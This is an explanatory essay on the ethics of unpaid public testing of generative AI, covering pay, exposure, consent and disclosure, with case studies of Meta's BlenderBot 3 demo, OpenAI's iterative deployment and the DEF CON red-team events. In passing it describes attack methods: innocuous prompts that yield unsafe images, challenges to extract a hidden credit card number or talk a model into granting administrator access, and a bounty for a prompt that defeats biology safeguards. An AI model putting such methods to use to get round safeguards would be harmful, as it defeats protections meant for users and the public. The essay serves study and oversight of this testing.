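# The Ethics of Using Unpaid Members of the Public to Find Harms in AI Systems

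## Who finds the harms in AI systems, and on what terms

Generative AI systems, of which ChatGPT is the best known, produce text, images, speech or video in reply to a request, usually one typed in ordinary language. Sometimes the reply is harmful. It may contain a slur, an unrequested sexual image, wrong medical advice or help with planning an attack. Developers learn about such failures through harm discovery, which means finding a system's harmful outputs or actions by any method. Software does some of this work, but much of it still consists of a person typing a request and reading the reply.

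A few of the people who find harms in AI systems earn a salary for it, and others are paid by the hour or compete for prizes. Most earn nothing, and many of these do not think of themselves as testers because they were just using a chatbot and reported something vile it produced. The ethical dispute is about whether this arrangement fairly divides the work, the rewards, and the exposure to offensive or disturbing material, which testers see, hear or help to produce.

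### Why nobody can list the harms in advance

The developer of a generative model, the trained program at the core of a generative AI system, cannot list most of the ways it might hurt someone and test for each, as a kettle manufacturer can. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people who run or take part in testing for such harms, and report four reasons in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. Users can type anything, and the model can produce an almost unlimited range of answers. Developers do not fully know what is in the training data, the huge collections of text and images from which a model learns. Customers use the model in ways its developer did not foresee. And because the model takes instructions in plain language, anyone who can use it can also attack it.

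Innocent requests can also produce harmful results. In a 2023 public challenge called Adversarial Nibbler, participants searched for safe-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. A request for people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people, and prompts containing "full body", "beach" and "ocean" produced nudity. A filter that scans requests for offensive words would have passed them all. Other faults are hard to imagine until someone encounters them. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered.

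What counts as harm depends on the context and on who is judging. An invented drug dose does no damage in a short story but may do a lot in a clinic. Almost everyone accepts that a model should not leak private information, but people disagree about what a fair picture of the world looks like. In February 2024, Google's Gemini caused offence by drawing multi-racial German soldiers of the Nazi era, apparently because a hidden step added diversity to users' requests. Google had meant that step to correct a bias.

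All this is a good argument for having many testers of many kinds, but not for leaving them unpaid, though the two claims are easy to confuse. It also explains why automation has not removed the need for human testers. Developers already use one model to attack another, at far greater volume than people can manage, but several practitioners interviewed by Singh and colleagues pointed out that a person still has to decide whether the output is bad and what to do about it.

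### From wargames to the thumbs-down button

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly in order to record and fix its faults. The United States military coined the term for exercises in which some of its forces played the enemy. The colour refers to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War, according to Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*. Computer-security teams adopted the idea and broke into their own organisations' networks before attackers could. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and other large developers had done the same by 2022. The term's meaning loosened as its use spread. One security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that much of what is now called red-teaming is routine checking that should have happened before release.

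Relying on the public has a different history. In the mid-2000s, web companies began releasing software early, changing it continually, and letting outsiders report what was broken, a practice the industry called "perpetual beta". Companies that had once threatened hackers began paying them to report flaws. Social media platforms had far more posts than they could check, so they asked users to flag the bad ones. The report buttons in today's chatbots copy that design.

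Platforms also paid content moderators, often through outsourcing firms, to act on the flags by reviewing users' posts and removing what broke the rules. Writers compare AI testing with this older job most often, because the material is so similar (hate speech, graphic violence, child abuse, self-harm) and because moderators have done the work long enough to show its effects, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Unlike moderators, red-teamers also have to think up the material they judge. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, describe testers as exposing themselves to harmful content that they help create.

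### Eight ways to be a tester

A tester is anyone whose use of a system reveals its harms, whether or not they set out to test it. This definition includes people who take part on very different terms.

Members of an employed red team have the security of a salaried job, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be in no position to refuse a request to test, and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. Many are not specialists. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 15 people in the field, including engineers and product managers who test alongside other duties. More than half had under a year's experience.

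Contract testers are paid by the hour or by the task, directly or through a vendor. In its early days, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, hired several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". Some kept reusing one stock request for an insult with new words swapped in, because they earned more by finishing more tasks.

Invited experts know things the developer doesn't, such as medicine or a region's politics. OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* (2023), an open call for such experts, offered to pay them for their time and asked for as little as five hours a year. It put the work under a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids testers to reveal what they learn. Gillespie and colleagues describe experts who receive credits for using the model, job opportunities or bragging rights instead of money.

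A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid report of a fault. The developer decides which faults count, and people who find none are not paid. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes tricks that only get a model to use rude language, so someone who spends an evening getting a chatbot to produce ordinary abuse would not be paid.

A prize contest has a closing date and a few winners, who take money or credits. Everyone else has tested for free.

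Volunteer events gather people for a few days and attract them with the chance to learn or serve the public. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get eight developers' models to produce harmful output. The organisers made it easy enough for novices, even children, to join in.

A public demo is an unfinished system that a developer opens to anyone, partly to collect feedback on its faults, as Meta did with its chatbot BlenderBot 3 in 2022.

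People can also report harms during ordinary use, without a special event. ChatGPT's thumbs-down button opens a short menu of complaints, though Gillespie and colleagues say it is unclear how these reach the designers. They would not strictly call this red-teaming, since the user need not be trying to break anything, but the user is still testing the system.

Public testing is the discovery of harms by people whom the developer neither employs nor contracts to find them. Bounty hunters, contestants, volunteers, demo users and ordinary users all do it. The table gives typical terms, though practice varies a good deal between developers. Much of the detail on experts and bounties comes from OpenAI's published terms.

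| Arrangement | Who chooses the task | Pay, and when it comes | Likely exposure | Support | Who owns the findings | May the tester publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed red team | Employer | Salary, whatever turns up | Repeated, often severe | Sometimes counselling through the employer | Developer | Rarely |
| Contract tester | Developer or vendor | By the hour or task | Repeated, often severe | Some projects give warnings and opt-outs | Usually the developer | Usually not |
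| Invited expert | Developer sets the area; the expert may widen it | Fee for time, or credits | Depends on the field | Varies by project | Depends on the contract; usually confidential | Often only with the developer's approval |
| Bug bounty | Developer sets the scope; the hunter picks the method | Only for a valid report | Depends on the scope | At the developer's discretion | Programme rules decide | Only if the rules allow |
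| Prize contest | Organiser | Winners only, at the end | Depends on the theme | At the organiser's discretion | Contest rules decide | Depends on the rules |
| Volunteer event | Organiser, often from a list of harms | Nothing, as a rule | Brief, sometimes graphic | Varies; DEF CON had therapists on call | Organiser and developers, by agreement | Depends on the organiser; DEF CON's data are open |
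| Public demo | User | Nothing | Unpredictable | Perhaps a warning | Developer keeps the feedback | Usually, within the terms of use |
| Ordinary use | User | Nothing; some users pay a subscription | Usually mild, occasionally severe | Little or none aimed at testers | Developer keeps the feedback | Usually, within the terms of use |

Requiring testers to stay within the terms of use can rule out good-faith testing, because probing a public model without permission may break those terms. Singh and colleagues note that United States law does not currently protect good-faith testers who break them from a suspended account or a lawsuit. Some researchers therefore want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith.

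### Four questions that come apart

Arguments about unpaid testing tend to run several complaints together. It helps to take them singly.

Whether the work is fairly rewarded depends on more than money. An academic who tests under contract told Singh and colleagues that each model taught her something she could use on the next, though she did not depend on the fees for a living. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access to a model is valuable enough to give testers an unfair head start in research or business. Testers may also receive public credit. Under its policy on security reports, OpenAI promises to name reporters on request, but any bounty is at its discretion. Rewards can also depend on timing and luck. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), vetted applicants looked for one prompt that would defeat the model's safeguards on five biology questions, and the main reward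 was for the first to succeed on all five. Someone who worked just as hard but came second could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI (2026) has since made the programme permanent and doubled the reward for a full success.

Whether testers' exposure to harmful output is fair depends on who sees the worst of it, how much they see, and whether anyone helps them afterwards. Good pay alone does not make it fair. Ahmad and colleagues list psychological harm among the risks of red-teaming and are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. A developer would want these testers because they are often the best placed to recognise insults aimed at them.

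Informed consent means agreeing freely, with an understanding of what will happen and what could go wrong. An employee who cannot easily refuse is not wholly free to agree, and a chatbot user who never knew that she was testing lacks that understanding. If nobody can list a model's harms in advance, a developer cannot tell even a willing tester exactly what she is agreeing to see, and can honestly describe only what has turned up before. Ahmad and colleagues call for informed consent, fair compensation and mental health resources, but they are writing about people who join an organised red-teaming effort, not users who press a thumbs-down button without having been recruited.

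There is a decent case for keeping some of what testers find secret, because a working method of getting round a model's safeguards is useful to people who want to misuse it, but the restrictions can cover much more than such methods. OpenAI's biology bounty puts every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces contract terms under which outside assessors need written approval before they publish, although the company says payment never depends on the results. Developers also control whether testers learn what came of their findings, and consultants told Singh and colleagues that developers rarely let them know what had been fixed. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* questions whether findings from an open contest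 lead to "meaningful changes or merely documentation".

An arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail another. Some contract testers interviewed by Singh and colleagues wanted to remain free to speak publicly about a safety problem they knew of. They feared that discussing it with the company would bring it under their non-disclosure agreement, so they often chose not to raise it there. Unlike volunteers, these testers were paid, but the terms attached to their pay discouraged them from reporting the problem to the only organisation that could have fixed it.

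## The case for releasing unfinished systems to everyone

Developers who open an unfinished system to the public don't have to claim that it is safe. They can argue instead that public use is the best way to learn how it isn't. Meta and OpenAI have both defended this view at length, and although neither sets it out formally, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Testers in a laboratory cannot imitate the way the public will use a system.
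2. A harm costs less if the developer finds it early, while the system is weak and has few users, than if it turns up later.
3. The developer warns early users, who can leave whenever they like and who get something they value.
4. So the developer is justified in opening an unfinished system to everyone.

The argument also assumes that the developer will fix the problems it finds, since otherwise the early users suffer for nothing. The first two premises would support admitting a few thousand people just as well as admitting everyone. Meta's BlenderBot 3 demo is a good test of the argument because the company later published a large share of the conversations people had with the chatbot.

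### BlenderBot 3, August 2022

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website on 5 August 2022, nearly four months before ChatGPT appeared. The chatbot could search the internet and store notes on what a user had told it. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) write that the demo's goal was "to collect failings of our model through organic feedback", meaning feedback from ordinary users rather than paid workers.

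Cost was another reason for public release. In their technical report *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) wrote that buying training conversations from crowdworkers "does not ultimately scale in size" and may not reflect what ordinary users care about. They advocated public deployment to avoid both problems.

Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a demo open only to adults in the United States. Users had to acknowledge that the demo was for research and entertainment only and could make untrue or offensive statements, and they had to agree not to provoke such statements on purpose. It is harder to say whether clicking through a page like this amounts to informed consent. Researchers received each conversation, with identifying details removed, unless the user unticked a box.

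Every message from the chatbot had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. A thumbs-down opened a menu of five complaints: off-topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and other. The user then received a stock apology and was sometimes asked what a better reply would have been. A filter checked both sides of the conversation and changed the subject if it detected anything unsafe.

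The rule against provocation more or less forbids red-teaming, which is odd for a project meant to collect failings. Many people ignored it. Xu and colleagues class about 30 per cent of participants as adversarial or toxic, and they found those conversations useful for improving the model, so Meta gained from behaviour that its terms prohibited.

Despite the filter, the chatbot was producing antisemitic tropes within days and denying that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election, as Meyer (2022) reported in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'*. It also told people that it was a Christian and a plumber. Microsoft had quickly withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after similar trouble, but Meta kept BlenderBot 3 online. On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, acknowledged that the offensive replies were painful to see but argued that public demos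 were important for building robust systems and closing the gap that remained before such systems could become products. She also pointed to the entry conditions and to Meta's investment in safety research.

Meyer thought this was "actually fair enough". But the demo was open only to adults in the United States, and he complained that he couldn't try it from Berlin and that a chatbot corrected only by Americans might end up with American biases.

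### What 286 flags can and cannot show

Pineau reported in the statement that Meta had collected 70,000 conversations and that a quarter of participants had given feedback. Users had flagged 0.11 per cent of the chatbot's 260,000 messages (about 286) as inappropriate. They complained far more often that a reply made no sense (1.36 per cent) or was off-topic (1 per cent).

The total of 286 counts clicks, so it may miss offensive messages that nobody reported. Three-quarters of participants gave no feedback at all, which does not mean that they saw nothing offensive. Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023), in *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, watched 40 people use the chatbot and found that rating a message interrupted the conversation. One participant explained, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it." People may therefore be less likely to report problems when they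 are absorbed in a chat.

It is also unclear what the 260,000 messages were. If they were all the chatbot's messages in those 70,000 conversations, each conversation contained fewer than four on average, whereas the conversations Meta later analysed averaged about twelve. If they were only the messages users rated, nearly all the ratings must have been favourable, but in the later data people pressed thumbs-down about as often as thumbs-up. They may have been the messages shown to the quarter of participants who gave feedback, which would fit the later conversation lengths better but leave out the messages everyone else saw.

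Xu and colleagues obtained a better measure by paying crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages from the demo's first three and a half months, with three people rating each message. The raters found 1.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, roughly ten times the share that users had flagged. The chatbot sent 2.76 million messages in the conversations under study, so the raters' figure implies about 30,000 inappropriate ones, compared with the 2,272 that users flagged.

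That estimate is rough because the raters and the users often disagreed. The raters saw nothing wrong with 46 per cent of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. Some users may have flagged messages out of mischief, while others may have recognised an insult that a stranger reading the transcript missed.

The chatbot also sent offensive messages to people who weren't asking for them. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the filter had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. In the other conversations, which they called standard, the raters judged 0.59 per cent of the chatbot's messages inappropriate. That comes to around 11,600 messages, over a third of the estimated total of inappropriate messages.

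### What Meta did with the conversations

The demo supports the premise that laboratory testers cannot imitate real use. Before the launch, Meta ran a limited trial with a little advertising, and users flagged 0.16 per cent of 9,197 messages from the full-sized model, or about 15. Xu and colleagues recall that those early users were much less adversarial than later ones. After the launch attracted press and social media attention, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. Even a trial with members of the public did not show how a larger and more curious crowd would behave.

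The results for the safety filter were similar. The researchers scored it out of 100 on a measure that rewards catching unsafe messages and penalises false alarms. The original filter scored between 80 and 94 on four existing test sets, most of them built with crowdworkers, but only 51 on conversations from the demo. After they retrained it on labelled messages from the demo, that score rose to 98. The comparison is slightly biased against the original filter because it had already screened the demo, so any unsafe messages left in the data were ones it had missed. Still, the retrained filter did no better than the original on the existing test sets, which suggests that the demo contained something those sets lacked.

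Most of the value came from users' conversations rather than their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users who never rated a message still contributed by chatting. Training the model directly on the ratings brought no significant gain. The ratings helped when the researchers used them to train a second program that scored all the other messages, but adding the paid workers' ratings helped more. Paid workers also still had to read offensive material from the demo to label it.

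In June 2023 Meta announced BlenderBot 3x, a version trained on conversations from the demo. Raters judged 94.4 per cent of its replies good, against 85.3 per cent for the original, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3 to 0.4 per cent. Those figures come from conversations that had been harmless up to the rated reply, so they are weak evidence of how the full-sized model coped with provocation. Meta also released the data from everyone who had agreed to share it, which Xu and colleagues put at more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. This let outside researchers study the demo's failures, which they could not do with the commercial chatbots of the time.

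### OpenAI and gradual release

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) presented the launch as a way to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses, and as the latest step in what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases systems in stages and applies the lessons of each release to the next. The company hoped an easy interface would bring in reports of problems it did not yet know about, and it ran a feedback contest with credits as prizes. It was especially interested in harmful output that arises when users are not trying to provoke it.

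OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, gives the fullest version of the theory. OpenAI now believes that AI progress is continuous, so people can learn something about each system from the one before it. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt. If very powerful AI were instead to arrive in one sudden jump, experience with today's systems would be poor preparation, and it would be sensible to treat even weak systems with great caution. OpenAI says it took that approach in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2.

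The claim that developers can learn from early harms while they are still minor depends on those lessons applying to later systems. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A filter trained on BlenderBot's insults will help with the next chatbot's insults, but it may not help much with a system that can spend days carrying out a task by itself.

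Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the 2025 statement rewrote the company's history and subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He is not against learning from deployment, and Shuster and colleagues cite work he led at OpenAI to support the point that harms in deployment are often unexpected. His objection is about the burden of proof. One can accept that release teaches a developer a great deal and still think that the developer should first have to show that the release is safe enough.

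OpenAI has more recently described a more cautious practice. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards from those failures, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is good evidence that real use reveals failures that tests miss. But the model was used inside the company, under monitoring, so the episode doesn't support giving the public access from the start.

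Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended iterative deployment again at the DealBook summit on 18 November 2026. He called contact with reality the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report based on New York Times coverage. Twelve days later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for continuing to build AI while limiting how far its abilities exceed people's. They want developers to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Under that proposal, learning from release would not be enough by itself.

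### Early users pay for later ones

Even if the argument about learning is entirely true, a benefit to future users, however large, does not by itself justify harm to present ones. Someone who received an antisemitic reply in August 2022 gained nothing when a different person got a politer chatbot in June 2023.

Developers answer that early users benefit too. These users get a free chatbot, know it may misbehave, and can stop using it. Altman made a broader version of this argument in an October 2026 interview with Politico, saying that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. That might be right for society as a whole, but it does not settle who should accept the harm or whether those people are the ones who benefit.

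Behrooz and colleagues asked 40 BlenderBot users to rate the experience out of five. The median rating was 3.5 for how engaging the conversation was, about 3 for wanting to talk to the chatbot again, and 1, the lowest possible, for offensiveness. These participants were earning $100 for a 90-minute session, so they may not resemble people who tried the chatbot out of curiosity, but their ratings suggest it was mildly entertaining and seldom offensive. For an adult who wanted to try it, that entertainment seems worth an occasional rude reply. The case is stronger for ChatGPT, which some users value enough to pay for.

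Freedom to leave protects people only after they have seen the first offensive message. It also does nothing for the people the antisemitic remarks were about, most of whom had never visited the website or agreed to anything. A developer could reply that a remark does outsiders little damage when it is shown to one user who knows the source is unreliable, and that a less bigoted chatbot will eventually benefit outsiders too. That argument is reasonable for private conversations but weaker once the chatbot's remarks spread, and BlenderBot's were in the news within days.

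### Small rates and large numbers

Meta's first count recorded 286 flags, or 0.11 per cent of messages. At that rate, a chatbot that sent 100 million messages a day would receive 110,000 flags. If flags catch only a tenth of what raters would object to, the true number of objectionable messages would be over a million a day.

Developers can reply that the rate of offensive messages should fall as they learn, and with BlenderBot 3x it fell to about a third, according to the raters. But the total falls only if use grows more slowly than the rate shrinks. If four times as many people had used BlenderBot 3x in the same way, they would have seen more offensive messages in total than the original's users did.

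They can also reply that some faults are too rare to find without many users. If a fault appears at random in a proportion p of messages, the chance of seeing it at least once in n messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a fault appears once in 100,000 messages, a laboratory team that reads 10,000 messages of ordinary use has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, while 300,000 messages raise the chance to 95 per cent. Skilled testers who search for faults should do better, but only for the kinds of fault they think of.

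This is a good reason to have many users, though not an unlimited number. At twelve chatbot messages per conversation, 300,000 messages is about 25,000 conversations, and Meta had almost three times that many within days of the launch. The developer also has to notice the fault when it appears. If users report only one case in ten, the developer needs ten times as many conversations for the same chance of a report, or about 250,000. That is slightly more than Meta analysed from the demo's first three and a half months. The developer could instead admit fewer people and pay someone to read the chatbot's messages to them.

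## The case for public testing as a form of public oversight

Developers value public testing for what it teaches them. Others think the public should test AI systems, even if developers learn nothing from it, because the public has to live with those systems. Many of these people distrust developers and see public testing as a check on powerful companies. A company that tests its own systems can choose which faults to look for, which ones count and whom to tell.

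Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests, made the case for public testing in a 2024 report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). It accepts that security and trade secrets sometimes justify closed testing, but objects that the developer then both defines what its model should do and judges whether the model does it. It also argues that democratic control of a technology has to start with the people it will be used on. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) put it more bluntly in *To Err is AI*: "Without effective citizen testing, AI systems are tested on citizens themselves."

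Unlike the developers' argument, this one depends on who sets the task and what happens to the findings. A thumbs-down button that worked perfectly would satisfy a developer who wanted information, but it would provide no oversight if only the developer saw the reports. A test that merely confirmed known faults would waste the developer's time, but it could be very useful to a public that had not been told about them. Forty people, rather than millions of users, could provide oversight if they chose their own questions and published the answers.

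Some supporters of public testing don't want the public involved in everything. A risk specialist who helped organise a public event told Singh and colleagues that people don't care how AI is designed and "just want to be protected". She valued red-teamers to the extent that they could provide that protection.

### DEF CON, August 2023

The best-known attempt to put the argument into practice took place at DEF CON in Las Vegas. Humane Intelligence ran it with AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, and SeedAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider access to AI.

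AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* traces the idea for the public testing event to the 2022 conference, where visitors played with image generators and one got explicit pictures by asking for "good nurses". AI Village's founder, Sven Cattell, began planning something larger, and a few developers were interested. After ChatGPT came out, users posted thousands of examples of its failures without warning OpenAI first, and the developers' lawyers and communications staff assumed the hackers would do the same. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel. SeedAI's founder, Austin Carson, revived the plan with a trial for 30 community college students in March, and the White House science office gave its support.

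After negotiating with developers, the organisers agreed to hide which model was which and to hold back the findings for six months. The delay is easy to defend because it gives a company time to fix a fault before other people exploit it, but the anonymity seems mainly to protect reputations.

Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models. The organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports 2,244 participants over two and a half days. They included 220 community college students and others from groups that usually encounter new technology late, and more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a historic district of Tulsa. JD Supra's *DefCon Chronicles* reports waits of an hour or more.

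Each participant then had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 challenges as possible. In one, they tried to extract a hidden credit card number. In others, they tried to get the model to make arithmetic mistakes, invent a mountain range, explain how to spy on someone, excuse child marriage or assert that some groups of people are worth less than others. Judges awarded points, and the only prizes were graphics processors worth about $4,500 each for the three highest scorers.

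Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who led the design of the challenges, said in the press release that she did so "in equal partnership with the LLM companies, White House, and civil society organizations". The companies being tested therefore helped set the task, but did not have sole control of it.

The format also affected what people looked for. The organisers' slides of first results, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record 17,469 conversations. The credit card challenge drew 2,350, while the challenge on false information about citizens' rights drew only 275, and the one on models treating a minority group differently through excessive caution drew 191. Three puzzle-like challenges (the credit card, the sums and persuading a model to hand over administrator access) together accounted for 31 per cent of all conversations. The organisers had recruited people for their varied life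 experience, but with a time limit and a leaderboard, many participants apparently preferred the puzzles.

The organisers accepted 2,702 (about 42 per cent) of the 6,384 conversations that participants submitted as successes. Judging was difficult. At a trial event in July, Cattell had found submissions he couldn't grade because he lacked the cultural background, and he concluded that no one person could grade them all fairly.

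### What came of it

The organisers had promised a report in February 2024 and the full data in August. Iyengar (2024), who had taken part, writes in *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* that Humane Intelligence published the report on 3 April. The conversations went online too. Many of the successful methods looked like ordinary use. One participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which is false, and the chatbot attributed this to its large reserves of high-quality ore. The report concluded that users could mislead a model in the same way without meaning to.

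But the data did not identify the company behind each reply, so a reader could learn that chatbots in general accept false premises, but not whose chatbot did so most often. Even researchers would struggle to compare the models, because some companies had supplied research versions with little safety training and others complete systems with extra filters. Employees of Google and Cohere were among the report's five authors, and every partner received it for review before publication, although the report describes its analysis as independent.

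Neither the report's summary nor AI Village's retrospective names a fault that a company fixed as a result. AI Village later wrote in *Generative Red Team 3* that the contest "did not lead to the discovery of unknown flaws" or show how to improve the models. It added that the findings from its first two events were in formats that companies struggled to use at scale.

That is a poor return for a developer, but it is less damning for someone who wants oversight, because thousands of people saw for themselves how easily the models failed. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says such an exercise can be a great way to educate the public about the need for better testing. Still, education falls well short of oversight if nobody can use the results to hold a particular company to account.

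### Later events

AI Village changed the design in August 2024. Its second event tested one model, OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. The institute published a model card, a document describing what OLMo was meant to do, and participants had to show that it did something else. McGregor and colleagues report that 495 people produced 200 reports and earned a total of $7,400, including $2,350 that went to one security engineer.

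Staff from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports, while volunteers argued the participants' side. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed a single bad answer instead of a pattern. They also changed the rules after the first day and stopped paying $50 for individual tricks that got round the model's safeguards, which annoyed the engineer, who had been relying on them. The developer therefore kept more control over what counted as a finding than any company had in 2023.

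Yet this event had a result that anyone can check. A policy researcher noticed that the model card's sweeping claims implied OLMo could give legal advice, and showed it doing so, sometimes with invented content. During the event, the judges changed the card to rule out that use. The change was small and affected only the model's description, but the public could see who had prompted it and why.

Although Cattell had helped to run both contests, he wrote afterwards that "Public red teaming an AI model is not possible," as quoted in Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*. His reason was that developers' documents are too fragmented to establish what a model is supposed to do, so testers cannot show that a company has broken a commitment. Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025) reports that he also thinks one-off events are not enough and wants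 the industry to track flaws continuously, as computer security does through a public catalogue. AI Village's third event, in 2025, offered bounties for errors in the evaluations that developers use to support their claims, because the 2024 event had shown that faulty evaluations can give false assurance. A group of researchers has since built a shared reporting system, FLARE-AI, which MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents as a way to get findings to the people who can act on them.

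Other organisers have tried narrower tests. In January 2024 the journalist Julia Angwin and the former White House official Alondra Nelson gathered election officials, journalists and experts to put election questions to five models and rate the answers. The participants found many inaccuracies. In Tulsa, SeedAI and the community group Black Tech Street combined testing with practical tasks such as planning a business. Humane Intelligence took part in a Singapore challenge on cultural and linguistic bias that covered nine countries.

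Government involvement does not guarantee that test results will be made public. In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking several systems in an exercise run by Humane Intelligence and NIST, the United States standards agency. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards, but the results were not released, reportedly for political reasons, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report they had written "was never published". Although the testers were independent of the developers, the public learned of their work mainly from the press.

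### Why people take part

Singh and colleagues conducted interviews and observed three events: DEF CON 2023, the election project and the Tulsa event. One of the two organisations behind their study, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, had helped to host the DEF CON event. Although this meant they were not detached observers, they are fairly critical.

Participants had various aims, but none of those interviewed said that the main attraction was fixing a company's model. Amari, a community college student at DEF CON, enjoyed being among "all these extremely intelligent people" and wanted to stop Black children falling behind those who already used chatbots. Another participant said that many of her peers planned to start AI projects when they got back to college. A security specialist hoped that people who had made a model say whatever they liked would trust it less afterwards. Some came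 to show what they could do. These aims can conflict, because a contest that lets experts show their skill may leave beginners behind. A participant in Tulsa compared the event to feeding caviar to a baby, because he thought most people there were at "level zero to level one".

Zuri, another student at DEF CON, liked the idea of shifting power and making AI development fairer. But she worried that participants might give away personal information without understanding what they had agreed to, and she suspected that the companies, despite appearing friendly, were "just harvesting data".

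The researchers share some of her unease. They object that the public at these events can judge only systems that companies have already built, and has no say in whether or how to build them. They also object that typing prompts and labelling the replies turns people's concerns into training data, which they call a very narrow form of participation. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used", and at DEF CON in 2023 it was plainly a bit of both.

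### Checking without an invitation

People also investigate algorithms outside organised events. In September 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping of tall pictures seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. They posted test pictures with a white politician at one end and a Black politician at the other to see which one the site displayed. Twitter had looked for such a bias before launch and found none. After the users' tests, it ran a new analysis, found a modest preference for white faces, and in 2021 largely abandoned automatic cropping. That summer it offered prizes at DEF CON for finding further biases in the cropping program. Chowdhury, who designed the chatbot challenges two years later, led the Twitter team responsible.

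In 2021, Hong Shen, Alicia DeVos and colleagues named this activity "everyday algorithm auditing", in which users detect, make sense of and question a system's harmful behaviour during normal use. One person notices something odd, others hear about it, and they form and test guesses together. Sometimes the resulting pressure leads to a remedy. The researchers argue that users can find problems that formal audits miss, even without knowing how the algorithm works. In a 2022 follow-up study, DeVos and colleagues asked people to look for harmful results in image searches. Participants' own experiences of prejudice strongly guided where they looked, and discussing the results with others helped them decide what they had found.

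Judged as public oversight, this is better than most organised events, because users choose the question, no company edits the answer, and publication is immediate. But it works less well for chatbots. Anyone could put the same picture through Twitter's cropper and see the same result, whereas a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, in a conversation nobody else sees. A screenshot of one vile reply does not show how common such replies are. A responsible AI practitioner told Singh and colleagues that "you cannot make a policy on one example", and described the long job of finding similar cases and measuring the pattern, which users can seldom do alone.

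If users press the report button instead of posting in public, the finding goes only to the developer. Singh and colleagues, drawing on research into social media, add that flags reduce a complaint to a few preset categories and lose much of what the person meant.

### Free work and good publicity

The main criticism of public testing as oversight is a general version of Zuri's suspicion. Volunteers produce data that a company would otherwise have to buy. The company can then announce that thousands of hackers have tested its model, but it is not obliged to change anything. Gillespie and colleagues report that some critics regard red-teaming as "security theater", and they warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become a mere transaction.

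Supporters can reply that this criticism describes badly arranged events, and that independent organisers, published results and a power to compel fixes would address it. Events so far have had the first two safeguards only in part, and none has had a power to compel fixes.

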